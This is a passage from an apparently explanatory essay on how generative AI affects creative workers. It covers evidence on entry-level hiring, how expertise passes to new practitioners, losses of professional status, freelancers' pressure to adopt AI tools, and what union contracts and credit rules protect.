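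Unemployment insurance records leave out most people looking for their first job, because people who have never worked usually can't claim. So Frank and colleagues also studied over 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and again the gap began to open before ChatGPT's release. But graduates who had studied more of the material that language models handle well found work faster after the release, and earned more if they entered highly exposed jobs.

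Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply to such criticism in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They argue that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August update adds that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. This is probably their strongest argument. Frank's LinkedIn data on new jobs can't test it because they stop in December 2024.

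Another objection is that young workers suffer in every slowdown. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government employment records to compare the recent decline with those after the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Relative to older people's employment and to other industries, young people's employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16%, compared with about 15% and 18% in the two earlier periods, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those periods, whereas this time their employment seems to have held steady.

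A hiring slowdown can produce the same pattern even if employers aren't targeting juniors. Suppose 100 people aged 22 to 25 work at design firms, and each year 25 of them turn 26 and 25 new people join. If the firms halve their hiring for four years, the young group shrinks to 50 without any dismissals, while the older group hardly changes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises a similar argument that some of the apparent loss of entry-level jobs may come from a general slowdown in hiring.

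It is fairly clear that young Americans have found it harder to get jobs exposed to AI, but much less clear how much of this AI has caused. Interest rates probably started the decline, but they don't explain well why it has continued into 2026. These studies also cover all kinds of occupations. ADP's sample contains only full-time employees, mostly at larger firms, so it leaves out graduates who can't get a first freelance commission.

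### Where future experts would come from

If beginners can't get work, the profession may later run short of experts, because juniors become experts partly by working alongside them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) examines this problem for technology that does entry-level work while making experts more productive. Such technology would be purely beneficial if the supply of expertise were fixed, but by removing junior jobs it can gradually reduce the expertise it depends on.

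No single client has much reason to keep hiring beginners. An art director who commissions a small magazine illustration from a beginner pays perhaps £150 for an image that AI could generate for almost nothing. The beginner gets practice, feedback and a picture for her portfolio, but most of the benefit goes to whoever hires her ten years later. Every art director wants there to be good illustrators in 2036, but each is better off if others pay to train them.

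A shortage of experts isn't inevitable. Illustrators can practise without clients, and many already learn largely by posting work online. AI may also be able to teach beginners some of what they used to learn from senior colleagues. In the CREAATIF survey, 26% of respondents said AI had improved their opportunities to learn and progress, while 25% said it had reduced them. If experts did become scarce, their fees would rise and attract people to the work again, though the newcomers would need several years to train.

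### Losing rank and losing a future

An expert and a beginner can both report losing almost no income to AI and still have lost a great deal. A 55-year-old illustrator, for example, might see her income slip by only 4%, from £45,000 to £43,000, but lose much of her standing in the profession. Her clients still hire her, but they now send a generated picture and ask her to match it, and younger colleagues have stopped asking how she gets her effects.

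A 22-year-old graduate who never gets a first commission has no illustration work or income to lose, so she won't count among the people who lost work to AI. She may even be better off financially, because most British visual artists earn less than the full-time minimum wage and many other jobs pay more. She mainly loses the non-monetary rewards she had hoped for and the professional identity that would have come with them.

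The effect on their self-esteem may differ too. Losing status can be especially hard on people who had a lot of it, but the older illustrator has thirty years of published work as evidence that she is good. The graduate has no such evidence, so if clients don't answer her emails, she may well conclude that she lacks talent. But she has invested less in the profession and can more easily build an identity around something else.

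These losses can't be added up in pounds, and surveys count them very unevenly. Professional associations survey their members, who are mostly people already in the trade. Their results may therefore show an expert's loss of rank, but they probably miss the graduates who gave up before joining.

### Who can afford to refuse the tools

Most of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed never use generative AI. Refusing is riskier for a freelancer who competes mainly on price.

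The Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* are mostly in this position. Of the 30 interviewed, 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing human work, and 13 did both. Of the 11 in design and media, 10 used it. One graphic designer who uses AI said that a logo that once took three to five days now takes at most 15 minutes, and that many people are losing their jobs as a result. If he refused to use it, he would have to charge for several days of work that his competitors can do in a morning.

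Adopting the tools doesn't necessarily pay either. In a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, a company that sells design templates and AI tools, 58% used AI every day but only one in four reported any financial benefit (May 2026, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*). We would expect this in a competitive market. The first designer to halve her working time can keep her fee and take more jobs, but once everyone has done it, clients expect lower prices and using AI only prevents a loss.

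Younger people adopt generative AI more readily. In the CREAATIF survey, 67% of those aged 30 or under had used it in their work, compared with 31% of all respondents, and people in their forties had used it least. Beginners have no established way of working to give up and no reputation for handmade work to protect. They may also have less choice, if the jobs open to them already require AI skills.

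Refusing a contract that lets a company use your work for AI is harder than refusing to use an AI tool. One workshop participant would rather not sign such contracts, but said "I can't afford that loss of income all the time". A voice actor asked a company for a clause against cloning, and after some back and forth the company stopped replying. A famous actor could probably have got the clause, which is one way existing inequality leads to unequal protection from AI.

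### What unions, contracts and credit rules protect

Hollywood's screenwriters won some of the strongest protections against AI in the agreement that ended their five-month strike in 2023. Studios can give writers AI-generated material to work from, but must tell them that AI produced it. Studios can't use that material to reduce a writer's pay or credit to that of someone revising another writer's script, and they can't require writers to use AI.

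In post-editing, agencies pay translators less because a machine has done the first part of the job. The screenwriters' agreement rules out that reason for lower pay. If translators had the same rule, agencies could still use a machine but would save much less by doing so.

The screenwriters could win this because they have a strong union and negotiate with a few large employers. Freelance illustrators have neither advantage, and American competition law generally prevents independent contractors from setting fees together. Katell and colleagues explain that British unions can bargain with employers over AI that affects pay or hours, but 77% of the people they surveyed were freelancers.

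Union membership doesn't guarantee protection even where unions are active. Katell and colleagues cite a survey by Equity, the British performers' union, in which 61% of respondents had signed contracts that gave AI companies unlimited use of biometric data such as their voice or face. In the CREAATIF survey, union members seem no more likely than other respondents to try to keep their online work out of AI training. They make up just over three quarters of those who try, but also three quarters of the whole sample.

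Credit rules mainly protect status. British law gives authors and artists the right to be named and to object to harmful changes to their work, but they can waive these rights in a contract. Unions warn that some companies make the waiver a condition of being hired. Credits probably matter most to beginners, who need them to get their next job and are the least able to turn down a contract that removes them.

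Collective agreements can also widen the gap between people inside a profession and those trying to enter it. As Meng and Chen point out, an employer that protects its existing staff by hiring fewer newcomers shifts the loss to people who don't yet work there. New York's compositors made such a bargain, securing existing workers' jobs in a trade that would soon need no apprentices. The screenwriters' rules on pay and credit, by contrast, apply equally to a writer's first script, but they help new writers only once they are hired.
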